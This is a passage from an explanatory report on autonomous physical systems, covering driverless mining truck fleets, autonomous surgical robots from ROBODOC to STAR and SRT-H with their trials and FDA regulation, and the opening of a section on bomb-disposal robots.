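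The trucks also protect drivers by not carrying them. When lightning struck an autonomous truck in 2018, a tyre exploded and damaged the cab, which was empty. This protection doesn't depend on good driving software, but it doesn't extend to people who still work on the ground nearby.

Nearly all the productivity figures come from manufacturers and their customers. Komatsu reports that tyres and brakes last about 40% longer and maintenance costs are 13% lower, though Krishnan notes that these figures may vary from mine to mine. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) relays a report by the equipment maker Epiroc and the mining company Hancock Iron Ore that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes. That shows the system can work at large scale for a long time, but not how much the same trucks would have moved with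 drivers. The most convincing explanation for any gain is that the machines work more hours because they don't stop for lunch or shift changes. Some of the work moves to the control room, where controllers report heavy workloads and burnout.

### The fleet in 2025 and 2026

The number of autonomous trucks has grown much faster than forecasters expected. There were 1,070 in 2022, and one forecast put the total above 1,800 by the end of 2025. The research firm GlobalData had already counted 2,080 by July 2024 (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024*). It counted 3,832 a year later, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025), and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the total at 5,684.

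| July | World | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

These counts include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, so the number running without one is lower. Australia's count was 1,024 in July 2025, Canada's 344 and Chile's 208, according to Mining Technology. Even after this growth, autonomous machines made up only 4.2% of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders combined, according to a GlobalData estimate reported by Mining Technology.

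Nearly all of the recent growth was in China, while the rest of the world added only 99 trucks between July 2025 and July 2026. One Chinese supplier, CiDi, has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, most of them in China (Nordqvist 2026, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads*). The safety comparisons from BHP and Rio Tinto cover other trucks, largely in Australian iron ore mines. These comparisons are weak evidence about the Chinese fleets, which now make up two thirds of the total, because a driverless truck's safety depends heavily on the mine's roads, maps, network and staff.

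## Surgical robots in clinical use: autonomy cleared one task at a time

Surgeons cannot alter the body to suit a robot as mining companies rebuild roads to suit their trucks, but some parts of the body stay still or can be clamped. Robots began operating on these parts autonomously in the early 1990s, years before teleoperated robots became common in operating rooms. In this respect, surgery is more like the haul trucks, which mostly skipped teleoperation, than the underground loaders.

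According to *Robotic surgery*, the first robot to remove tissue from a person was PROBOT, which operated on a prostate in London in March 1991. Ropp describes the procedure in *Robots in the Operating Room*, an article from the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The surgeon measured the gland with ultrasound, and a computer worked out the shape and order of the cuts. The surgeon then guided the instruments into place, handed over to the robot and watched on a monitor. In November 1992 another robot, ROBODOC, milled a patient's thigh bone for a hip replacement in Sacramento, California.

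The teleoperated da Vinci, which came to dominate the market, followed in 2000. It grew out of research that the US military had taken up, hoping surgeons could treat wounded soldiers from behind the front. The surgeon sits at a console, and instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements. The robot makes no decisions, which Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, regard as the key feature that got such robots past regulators. This also let the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, argue that the surgeon is responsible for everything except technical failures. Of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company up to 2016, only two reached trial, though the company settled others.

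Teleoperation is also more flexible. A person at a console can respond when tissue moves, bleeds or looks different from the scan, so one machine can be used for many kinds of operation. ROBODOC could only mill bone for hip and, later, knee replacements. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025.

### Milling a thigh bone

In a cementless hip replacement, the surgeon fits the stem of an artificial joint into a cavity in the thigh bone, and the bone grows into the stem's porous surface. Surgeons traditionally make the cavity with a hammer and a toothed tool called a broach. This can leave gaps that let the stem move, which may be painful. The inventors of the surgical robot ROBODOC, veterinary surgeon Howard Paul and orthopaedic surgeon William Bargar, expected a more precise cavity to give better results.

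1. About a week beforehand, the surgeon put three small titanium pins into the thigh bone, and the patient had a scan.
2. At a computer, the surgeon chose an implant and placed a model of it in a three-dimensional image of the bone. This fixed the shape of the cavity.
3. In the operating room, the surgeon opened the hip, removed the damaged joint and clamped the bone in a frame.
4. The surgeon lined the robot up with the pins, which matched the plan to the real bone.
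5. If everything was correct, the surgeon pressed a start button and the robot milled the cavity.
6. The surgeon inserted the implant and closed the wound.

According to ECRI's *Product Review* (2014), the surgeon could pause, stop or recalibrate the robot during step 5 but could not steer it. The robot had supervised autonomy for that single step, and people did everything before and after it.

Jung (2016), in *ROBODOC® System*, describes the robot's safeguards. If the force on the cutter reached 1.5 kilograms, the robot stopped moving and switched the cutter off. At 3 kilograms, it cut the power to both the arm and the cutter. The designers also made the robot slow and weak so staff could stop it before it did harm. Software checked that the cutter's tip stayed within a permitted volume, with a 3-millimetre margin. It derived this volume from the implant's shape, separately from the file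 of cutting paths, so an error in that file could not also shift the limit.

DART had no such independent check when it collided with its target. But even ROBODOC's check could miss a mistake in matching the plan to the bone, since that mistake would presumably have moved the cut and the permitted volume together.

Bone suited this arrangement because it is rigid. A scan from the previous week still matches it, so the surgeon can approve the whole cut in advance. The robot can also stop at almost any moment, and the surgeon can finish the cavity with a broach. Soft tissue deforms under the tool, which makes a fixed plan much less useful. Robots that stitch or cut it by themselves, such as STAR and SRT-H, are still experimental.

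### What the trials measured

Paul and Bargar's team had operated on 23 dogs before the first patient, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This Robotic Medical Device Belongs in a Museum*. In October 1992 the FDA allowed a small human study after paying particular attention to the software and backup safety systems. The first of ten operations took nearly six hours, about twice as long as usual. The last, in February 1993, took two hours and 40 minutes, about as long as an operation by hand.

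The next study was a randomised trial of 136 hip replacements at three US centres. X-rays showed better implant fit and position in the ROBODOC group, and three thigh bones fractured during surgery in the manual group but none in the robotic group. But the robotic operations took longer and caused more blood loss, and patients' hip scores were no better. In Germany, where surgeons could already use the robot routinely, a report on 900 hip replacements also found no fractures during surgery.

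A later trial was much less favourable. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or to surgery by hand.

| | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Switched to manual surgery after a system failure | 13 | – |
| Average duration | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
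| Average difference in leg length afterwards | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Patients whose new hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat operations, apart from infections | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot did its task well, and patients' legs were closer to equal in length. But patients did worse in other ways, which Honl and colleagues attribute to muscle damage. In every repeat operation, surgeons found a torn tendon in one of the muscles that steady the hip. Two years after surgery, the hip scores of the two groups did not differ.

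The dislocation figures leave out the 13 patients whose surgeons had to switch to manual surgery, so the comparison is no longer strictly randomized. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the rate would be 15% in the robotic group, against 4% in the manual group. ROBODOC would have looked successful in a trial that measured only the cavity, because the harm arose in the parts of the operation around the automated step.

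The 13 conversions also show how much the robot depended on a surgeon who could still operate by hand. Conversions were less common in knee replacement, where *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that surgeons switched to manual surgery in five of the first 100 operations with ROBODOC.

Autonomous bone robots gradually fell out of use after the disappointment with ROBODOC, according to *Expanding Robotic Arm-Assisted Knee Surgery*, and surgeon-guided arms such as MAKO took their place. With these, the surgeon moves the cutter, and software makes the arm resist if the cutter leaves the planned region. Hospitals and surgeons made this change through what they chose to buy and use, and no regulator ordered it.

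### Radiation and water jets

CyberKnife treats tumours with radiation. A robot arm moves the radiation source around the patient, aims it from many directions and corrects its aim using X-ray images that track the target. *Surgery 4.0* explains that in this kind of treatment, the machine delivers a planned dose while the clinician supervises. The tumour may move as the patient breathes, but the beam doesn't push it aside as a scalpel would. Laser eye surgery works similarly. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, which then carries out a programmed sequence.

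A clinician can stop CyberKnife but cannot finish the treatment by hand or take back radiation already delivered. Approving the right plan and tracking the target correctly are therefore even more important than with ROBODOC. The evidence is also harder to interpret. Trials could compare ROBODOC with a surgeon holding a broach, but nobody aims a radiation beam by hand. CyberKnife is naturally compared with other radiation machines or with open surgery, and these comparisons test the whole treatment as well as the robot's part in it.

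Aquablation removes tissue from an enlarged prostate, as PROBOT did. The surgeon uses a camera and ultrasound to see the gland and map the tissue to remove, and a robot called AquaBeam then removes it with a heat-free jet of water. The prostate is soft, but the plan comes from images made during the operation, so the anatomy has little time to change. The surgeon then only has to approve the map, watch the jet and stop it if necessary. Attanasio and colleagues consider this task a commercially solved problem, while similar tissue removal elsewhere in the body is still being researched. Their judgement is about the technology and does not show that patients do better than after conventional surgery.

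### Six levels, graded differently

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale for medical robots modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Division of work | Example in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A teleoperated robot |
| 1: Robot assistance | The robot guides or assists while the user keeps continuous control | An arm that keeps the tool within set bounds |
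| 2: Task autonomy | The robot performs a task that a person starts and monitors | Stitching where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one | Carrying out an approved strategy without close oversight |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" |
| 5: Full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot surgeon, in 2017 still science fiction |

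Later writers have placed the same machines at different levels. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at Level 0, but Lee, Baker and colleagues put it at Level 1 in their 2024 review, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, because they reserved Level 0 for surgery without a robot. Lee and colleagues place a modern bone-milling robot at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* calls robotic bone milling Level 4. The original ROBODOC fits Level 2 better, since the surgeon chose the implant and its position and the software did not propose a plan.

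The main difficulty with the scale is that it combines who makes the plan with who carries it out. ROBODOC cut with little control from the surgeon but decided almost nothing about what to cut. Attanasio and colleagues would call such a machine "automatic", since it follows a predictable program and fails if conditions change too much. They reserve "autonomous" for robots that can make a new plan. Grading planning and acting separately, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did in 2000, describes ROBODOC better than any single number.

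### How the FDA decides

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot. Three routes to that permission are relevant here, according to Lee and colleagues and to *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by the FDA official Agler (2026).

| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device has moderate risk and resembles one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device, called the predicate, often without clinical trials |
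| De Novo | The device has moderate risk but no predicate | That specific controls can manage its risks; it can then serve as a predicate for others |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device has high risk | Safety and effectiveness, normally through clinical trials |

Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million with a 510(k) and $94 million with a PMA.

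All three routes depend on a device's risk, its intended use and what is already on the market. None of them assigns a level of autonomy or certifies that a robot is ready for one. The FDA regulates devices, not the practice of medicine, so it leaves the conduct of each operation to the medical profession. Regulators decided whether hospitals could buy ROBODOC, and the surgeon authorized it to proceed for each patient by pressing the start button. Yang and colleagues point out that this division would no longer work at the highest levels of autonomy, where the robot itself would be practising medicine. They suggest that the FDA could certify such a robot's design while the medical profession licenses it as it would a surgeon.

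ROBODOC's history shows that a device's regulatory route depends only loosely on its autonomy. Around 1993, the FDA put the robot in the high-risk class because no equivalent device existed. Mark Melkerson, an FDA official, told Ropp that the robot cut the patient without direct human control of the tool. It went on sale in Europe, but its manufacturer, Integrated Surgical Systems, was still working towards US approval when the FDA moved it to the 510(k) route in 2002, according to *ROBODOC advances* (2011). By then the company was short of money. Its annual report for that year, *Form 10-KSB*, shows that a second US trial had treated only 42% of its planned 188 patients.

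The FDA finally cleared ROBODOC in August 2008, after another company had bought the technology and invested $12 million. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) names three predicates, the already marketed devices with which ROBODOC was compared. They were the da Vinci, NeuroMate (which positions and holds tools during brain surgery) and a surgeon-guided arm for bone surgery. None of them milled bone by itself, as ROBODOC does. The summary compares the four robots on six features, such as whether they use a scan, a plan made before surgery and a robotic arm. The da Vinci lacks three of the six. The comparison doesn't include whether the surgeon or the robot moves the tool during the cut, and the summary describes ROBODOC as working "under direct control by the surgeon".

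The decision had evidence behind it. The company submitted tests on cadavers and dogs as well as two human trials, in which ROBODOC cut more accurately than a broach and patients had equivalent hip scores. Those results justify clearing the robot much better than its resemblance to a da Vinci does. But the summary does not mention the dislocations and repeat operations that Honl and colleagues had reported five years earlier.

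### Forty-nine cleared robots

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases for surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records, read 6,445 documents and identified 49 robots, grouping older versions with newer ones. They graded each robot by its most autonomous function, using FDA documents and manufacturers' websites. They excluded radiation robots, which make no incision, so CyberKnife is not among the 49.

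| Level | Robots | With clinical data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 | da Vinci |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | AquaBeam; Senhance, a teleoperated robot that can move its own camera |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Robots for bone milling, prostate biopsy and hair transplants |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – | – |

Forty-four of the robots had entered the market through a 510(k) and five, including AquaBeam, through De Novo. None had needed a PMA.

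Lee and colleagues' figures barely support the trend they see towards greater autonomy. Four of the 34 robots that the FDA first cleared in 2015 or later were above Level 1 (12%), compared with three of the 15 older ones (20%). The older group includes only robots that received a further clearance after 2015, and seven robots above Level 1 are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Grading each robot by its most autonomous function also makes some look more independent than they are. Senhance, for example, is graded Level 2 partly because its camera can move automatically, but a surgeon still controls its instruments.

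Six of the seven robots above Level 1 came with clinical data, but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1 did. More autonomous robots therefore seem to have undergone more testing, although the regulatory routes did not require it because of their autonomy.

### Small steps and stated uses

Critics worry that 510(k) clearances let autonomy grow without anyone examining the whole change, a problem known as "predicate creep". If a second robot is close enough to the first, and a third is close enough to the second, the third can reach the market even if it differs greatly from the first. ROBODOC adds to this worry because its autonomous milling was cleared in a single comparison with teleoperated and surgeon-guided predicates, and it could then serve as a predicate itself.

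The FDA judges each device for a stated use. It cleared ROBODOC only to prepare the thigh bone in a patient's first total hip replacement, and only where the robot could determine its position from rigid anatomy. Hospitals could not treat this clearance as proof that the robot was fit for other surgery, such as gallbladder removal. Manufacturers also have to submit significant changes for a new review. Momentis Surgical (2026), for example, needed another 510(k) clearance for a version of its Anovo robot that works through several incisions.

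This reply works well when a robot spreads from one operation to another, but less well when software takes over more of the same operation. A stated use specifies the procedure and body part, but it can leave open whether the surgeon steers the tool or only holds a stop button. ROBODOC's wording, "under the direction of the surgeon", fits both. A simple improvement would be to require companies to list, for each step, who plans it, who moves the tool and who can stop it, alongside the same list for the predicate device. Reviewers would then see any transfer of control, even if the rest of the robot had hardly changed.

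### Clearances and guidance in 2025 and 2026

Recent decisions still depend more on a device's novelty and intended use than on its autonomy. Reuters' *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026) reports that Ottava received a De Novo authorisation for general surgery in July 2026. A surgeon operates Ottava from a console, yet it went through De Novo, the route for devices without a predicate, whereas ROBODOC had been cleared as equivalent to existing robots. Agler's examples of devices with AI include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises instruments in the video and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one in the centre. A badly aimed camera can disrupt an operation, but it does not cut tissue, and the surgeon sees the mistake at once.

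The FDA has begun to address autonomy more explicitly. In August 2026, Agler warned manufacturers that adding an autonomous function to a moderate-risk device could mean it needs premarket approval (PMA). One risk she listed was that a machine could carry out an error before anyone could interrupt it. She recommended testing how people use the device as well as testing the algorithm.

In September the FDA published 50-page draft guidance on applications for surgical robots, setting out what it expects on delay, control of motion, software, clinical data and training. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the agency also scheduled a two-day workshop in December on robots with autonomous or remote-control functions. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the agency's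 priorities for fiscal 2027.

A separate FDA discussion paper, on medical devices that use generative AI, comes closest to a rule based on autonomy. It proposes to set requirements according to how far the device acts by itself, from giving information to taking action, and how much harm a wrong output could do (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). Under such a scheme, a robot that moves a camera and one that mills bone could need very different evidence even if they were equally autonomous. The law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* stresses that the paper is a basis for discussion and sets no requirements yet.

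## Experiments with autonomous surgery on soft tissue

Unlike the thigh bones that ROBODOC milled, intestines and gallbladders don't keep their shape. They shift with every breath, the gut contracts by itself, and tissue stretches when an instrument pulls on it. Blood can hide the target. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, adds that different organs can have similar textures and that anatomy varies between patients. It compares the body to the road a self-driving car travels on, and attributes most of the difficulty to that environment.

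Either the software or a person therefore has to keep revising the plan as the tissue moves.

### STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews two ends of intestine together. If the stitches are too far apart or too shallow, the join can leak.

In the first well-known experiment, STAR planned a single line of stitches in a pig's bowel and placed them while a person monitored each step. Supports held the bowel still outside the pig's body. Shademan, Decker and colleagues (2016) reported in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* that the robot got better results than expert surgeons did by hand or with a teleoperated robot, both in removed tissue and in living pigs. They compared stitch spacing, the pressure at which the join leaked, needle mistakes, time and how much the bowel narrowed, according to HospiMedica's *Autonomous Surgical Robots Outperform Human Hands*. They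 found no significant difference in needle mistakes, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016).

However, the surgeons competed against STAR and its supervisors together. STAR placed only 57.8% of the stitches without any adjustment, and Strickland notes in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that its supervisors occasionally reached in to help.

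In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues moved the task inside the abdomen, using keyhole surgery. The instruments and camera went in through small openings, and the bowel moved with the pig's breathing.

1. A surgeon cut the bowel, hung the two ends from threads and put markers on them that a near-infrared camera could see.
2. Software tracked the markers until the bowel paused between breaths, then measured its surface in three dimensions.
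3. It proposed two rows of stitches, one of them with extra stitches at the corners. If it expected the tool to hit the tissue, it warned the operator, who could ask for a new plan.
4. The operator chose a row.
5. STAR moved in and fired the needle during a pause in the breathing. The pause lasted 1.1 seconds and the needle needed half a second. An assistant cleared the loose thread, and STAR pulled the stitch tight.
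6. STAR checked the markers again. If any had moved more than 3 millimetres, over half the width of the tool's jaw, it recommended a new plan.
7. If a stitch had missed, the operator shifted the tool slightly and repeated it.

This fits Level 3 on Yang and colleagues' scale. The operator had to approve plans repeatedly, whereas a surgeon pressed ROBODOC's start button once.

Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel, which a motor moved as if the patient were breathing.

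| | STAR | Surgeons by hand | Surgeons with a da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowels joined | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Gap between stitches, with standard deviation | 3.05 ± 0.80 mm | 2.28 ± 1.04 mm | 1.58 ± 0.65 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average gap | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR needed clearly fewer attempts. Its advantage in consistency is less certain because it depends on dividing the variation by the average gap. Measured in millimetres, the gaps left by surgeons using a da Vinci varied less than STAR's. Saeidi and colleagues reasonably chose the relative measure because small gaps naturally vary less, but STAR was also aiming for 3-millimetre gaps, while the surgeons stitched as they would in a patient.

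### Four live pigs

STAR then operated on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand for comparison. After a week, the team removed the joined pieces of bowel and raised the pressure inside them until they leaked or reached the test's limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi).

| Pig | Stitches | Corrections | Time | Pressure reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 60 minutes | 0.23 psi |
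| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 56 minutes | 0.12 psi |
| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 66 minutes | 1.2 psi |
| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 67 minutes | 1.2 psi |
| By hand | 21 | 9 | 26 minutes | 1.2 psi |

In live pigs, people had to correct 29 of STAR's 86 stitches, or 34%, twice the share on artificial bowel. Saeidi and colleagues write that STAR completed "more than 83%" of the suturing autonomously, which matches the results on artificial bowel, but the figure in the pigs was 66%. They list causes that a motor-driven artificial bowel doesn't reproduce, such as swollen tissue that did not fit into the suturing tool's jaw, gas leaking from the abdomen, and skin that gave way under the threads.

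Two of STAR's four joins also gave way at a fifth or less of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood. Saeidi and colleagues report the average, 0.69 psi, and conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making a leak-free join, but their table doesn't support this. The weak joins may have done little harm, since both pigs gained weight during the week and their tissue healed about as well as that of the pig the surgeon operated on. But one operation by hand is not enough for a comparison. The team kept the number of animals low for ethical reasons, and couldn't use the hospital's da Vinci on pigs because it was reserved for people. The experiment shows that the method can work in a living abdomen, but not whether it works as well as a surgeon.

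The team also gave STAR less freedom in the live pigs than on the artificial bowel. The operator had to fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve each firing of the needle, and STAR moved more slowly and offered fewer plans. STAR's developers added approvals when a mistake could do more harm, whereas Orbital Express had dropped them as its fuel transfers succeeded.

### SRT-H

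STAR's engineers had written out its sequence of steps. SRT-H, a later system from Johns Hopkins University and its partners, learned its steps from recordings of people operating a da Vinci. Axel Krieger, a mechanical engineer at Johns Hopkins, worked on both robots.

SRT-H performs the middle part of a gallbladder removal, in which a surgeon normally closes and cuts the bile duct and artery attached to the gallbladder. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube and cuts between them, then does the same to the other. Counting the return to a starting position after each clip and cut, there are 17 tasks. A robot that got each task right 98% of the time and could not recover from a mistake would complete all 17 in only about 71% of operations (0.98¹⁷).

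SRT-H therefore has two models, one of which looks for mistakes. Every three seconds, the high-level model takes the five latest pictures from the camera inside the body and produces three outputs:

- the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube";
- a yes or no on whether the robot needs to correct itself;
- a correction in words, such as "move the right gripper away from me".

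If the answer is yes, the low-level model receives the correction; otherwise, it receives the task. It combines these words with pictures from the main camera and the cameras on the instruments to produce about two seconds of movement. A person can steer the robot in the same way, with an instruction in words.

To teach SRT-H to recover from mistakes, the team put the robot into bad positions, for example with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and recorded a person getting it out again. According to the project page of *SRT-H* (2025), the correction signal was set to "yes" for these recordings and "no" for ordinary ones. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 18,000 recordings from 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. According to Hansen and colleagues, the demonstrators were two non-clinical research assistants trained by a surgical resident, although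 Krieger described them as expert surgeons in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025).

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on eight gallbladders removed from pigs that it had not seen before. It completed every task on all eight without anyone intervening. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports that it corrected itself about six times per operation, and Mezha's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years* reports that it took just over five minutes. In a small comparison with one surgeon, it moved more smoothly but was nearly 41% slower. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that people could step in.

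*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the study, reports that the high-level model chose the next task correctly 97% of the time and recognised the need for a correction 95% of the time, but picked the right correction only 70% of the time. It can still succeed after a wrong choice because it gets another chance three seconds later. Another attempt can fix a missed grip but can't undo a cut to the wrong tube.

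"Zero help" is an exaggeration, because people reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. In the recordings used for training, a person had already separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue so that both were clearly visible. The team had also left out about 10% of the gallbladders because the tubes crossed or branched abnormally, but a surgeon has to treat patients with such anatomy. The organs had been removed from the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The robot performed well when the team put red dye on the tissue, but this tested whether the software could handle an unfamiliar colour. It didn't reproduce a cut artery, which keeps filling the view with blood until somebody closes it.

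Eight successes in a row are impressive for a procedure with 17 linked tasks, but they are too few to rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable in patients. They do show that the robot can recover from small aiming errors on tissue that a person has prepared.

### Learned surgery in living animals

Others have since tested learned systems in living animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) tested one that held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, software controlled only the camera, but for entire operations. A humanoid robot also helped remove a gallbladder in UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, but a surgeon controlled it.

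In the most ambitious of these experiments, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four live rabbits. They trained a model on the recordings and let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits. It completed three of the four operations, including the cut, which it made with an electric current. In the fourth, before the model could act, a safeguard stopped one arm at the handover because of its joint position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were healthy a week later.

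The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the model which phase of the operation it was in. Software was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but with the camera used in the live operations it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. SRT-H, a different system, had been very good at choosing the next task in its own laboratory, but the rabbit operations suggest that this ability may not carry over to a new camera, let alone a new hospital.

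Several checks limited what the model could do. The current came on only if the cutting instrument was closed, the system was armed, the operator's interlock permitted it and the model's signal for it was strong enough twice in a row. The robot would also abort if an instrument shifted sideways by more than 5 millimetres where it passed through the abdominal wall. The largest shift under the model's control was 0.84 millimetres.

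Yee and colleagues also compared 31 designs in a simulator and found that the usual laboratory score, which measures how closely a model reproduces recorded movements, could be misleading about safety. As they retrained more of the part that processes images, this score steadily improved, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Training on dead tissue first also made almost no difference once they had half of the live recordings. They conclude that a model for live tissue must learn from live tissue. This conclusion goes a little further than their evidence, since they did not try a model trained only on dead tissue in a live rabbit, but it fits with the doubling of STAR's corrections in live pigs.

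### Before the first patient

By December 2026, none of these teams had reported operating on a person. Krieger plans to have SRT-H operate on live pigs, show that the system is safe and effective, and then design a first human study and seek approval for it. He expects robots to take over suction or holding tissue within a few years, well before gallbladder removal. That order makes sense because a surgeon can usually correct badly held tissue or a badly aimed camera, but can't undo a cut through a duct.

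Reviews from 2026 ask for more than good results. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* calls for safety frameworks, real-time fail-safes, and new forms of regulation for decisions that people and machines share. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that regulators did not design existing rules for systems that keep adapting. A developer could avoid that problem by freezing the model before the trial. The other demands are harder to turn into a required number of animal tests or an acceptable failure rate. ROBODOC operated on 23 dogs before its first human patient, but that number is a poor guide because soft tissue is harder to operate on than bone.

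Krieger says the surgeon "can always intervene", and Yee and colleagues let the surgeon take back control at any moment. But this protects a patient only if the surgeon can notice a mistake and act before the robot makes it irreversible. Agler raised this risk for the FDA.

The experiments have hardly tested this. SRT-H never needed a human to intervene. In the rabbits, the model was in control for only 15 to 34 seconds per operation, the current was on for three to five of those seconds, and the one failure came before the model had made any movement. STAR's operators stepped in often, but mostly to repeat a stitch that had missed, which they could do without hurrying.

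A more convincing test would have the robot make realistic mistakes in live animals, without warning the surgeon, and measure how many the surgeon stops in time. It would also include bleeding and the abnormal anatomy that SRT-H's developers left out, to see whether the robot stops when it should not proceed. Until such results exist, a first human trial could require approval before every irreversible action, as STAR's team did with the needle. In the live pigs, supervision took about ten of an average 62 minutes, a modest delay for a first trial.

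## Bomb disposal: automating movement while people keep the decisions about explosives

In 1972, during the conflict in Northern Ireland, the British Army began sending a small remote-controlled vehicle called the Wheelbarrow towards suspected bombs. The operator stayed behind cover, so an explosion would destroy the machine instead of killing a person. A National Army Museum photograph shows a Wheelbarrow approaching a suspect car in Omagh in 1975. Early models delivered explosive charges as often as tools for disabling a bomb, according to *Goliath*, a post on the bomb disposal history blog Standing Well Back.

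Teleoperation already protects bomb technicians by keeping them at a distance, which removes the strongest argument for autonomy. Mars rovers needed autonomy because of the communication delay, and mining companies wanted it partly so that one person could handle three loaders. A bomb technician is usually close enough to get live video, and has only one robot and one suspicious object to handle.

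Some officers also distrusted complicated machines. In 1978 New Zealand's Colonel Campbell preferred the Wheelbarrow to two British rivals with more elaborate electronics, and compared it to "one club in a golf bag" (*Purchase of robots ‘insurance premium’*, Papers Past). Andy Stevens, a British lieutenant colonel, similarly thought the basic idea had not changed between Northern Ireland and Afghanistan, and listed "always put a robot into harm’s way" as one of the British principles (Shephard, 2011).

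The remaining arguments for autonomy are weaker but reasonable. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) calls time on task a key measure that autonomy could improve, and suggests that one technician might eventually operate several vehicles. Finishing faster also means that soldiers nearby, including the robot's operator, spend less time in danger. Radio links often fail in military settings, and a robot that can finish a movement by itself depends on them less.

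### A mission in seven steps

These arguments apply to some parts of a mission much more than to others. Software has made most progress with movement.

| Step | What software can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Driving out | Plan and drive a route to a selected point (prototypes) | Where to go, and when to take over |
| Inspecting | Build a three-dimensional model (prototypes); look for threats and people from a drone (trials) | Where to look, and what looks wrong |
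| Moving the arm | Bring the gripper to a selected point or object (prototypes); open a door (trials) | What to touch |
| Identifying the device | Suggest what an object is (trials) | What it is |
| Placing a tool | Move the arm to the chosen place | Which tool to use, and where to aim it |
| Firing | Pass on the operator's command | Whether and when to fire |
| Returning | Follow the outward path back (proposed) | When to leave |

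### How the software moves the robot

In click-and-go driving, the operator touches a target on the screen, and the robot plans a route and drives there. NREC's *EOD Robot Operator Assist* describes such a system, funded by the US Navy, for explosive ordnance disposal (EOD). A laser scanner at the front detects obstacles, and a ring of cameras gives the operator a view in all directions. The operator can take control at any time. While the robot drives, the operator can study the surroundings, which is probably a better use of a bomb technician's attention than steering.

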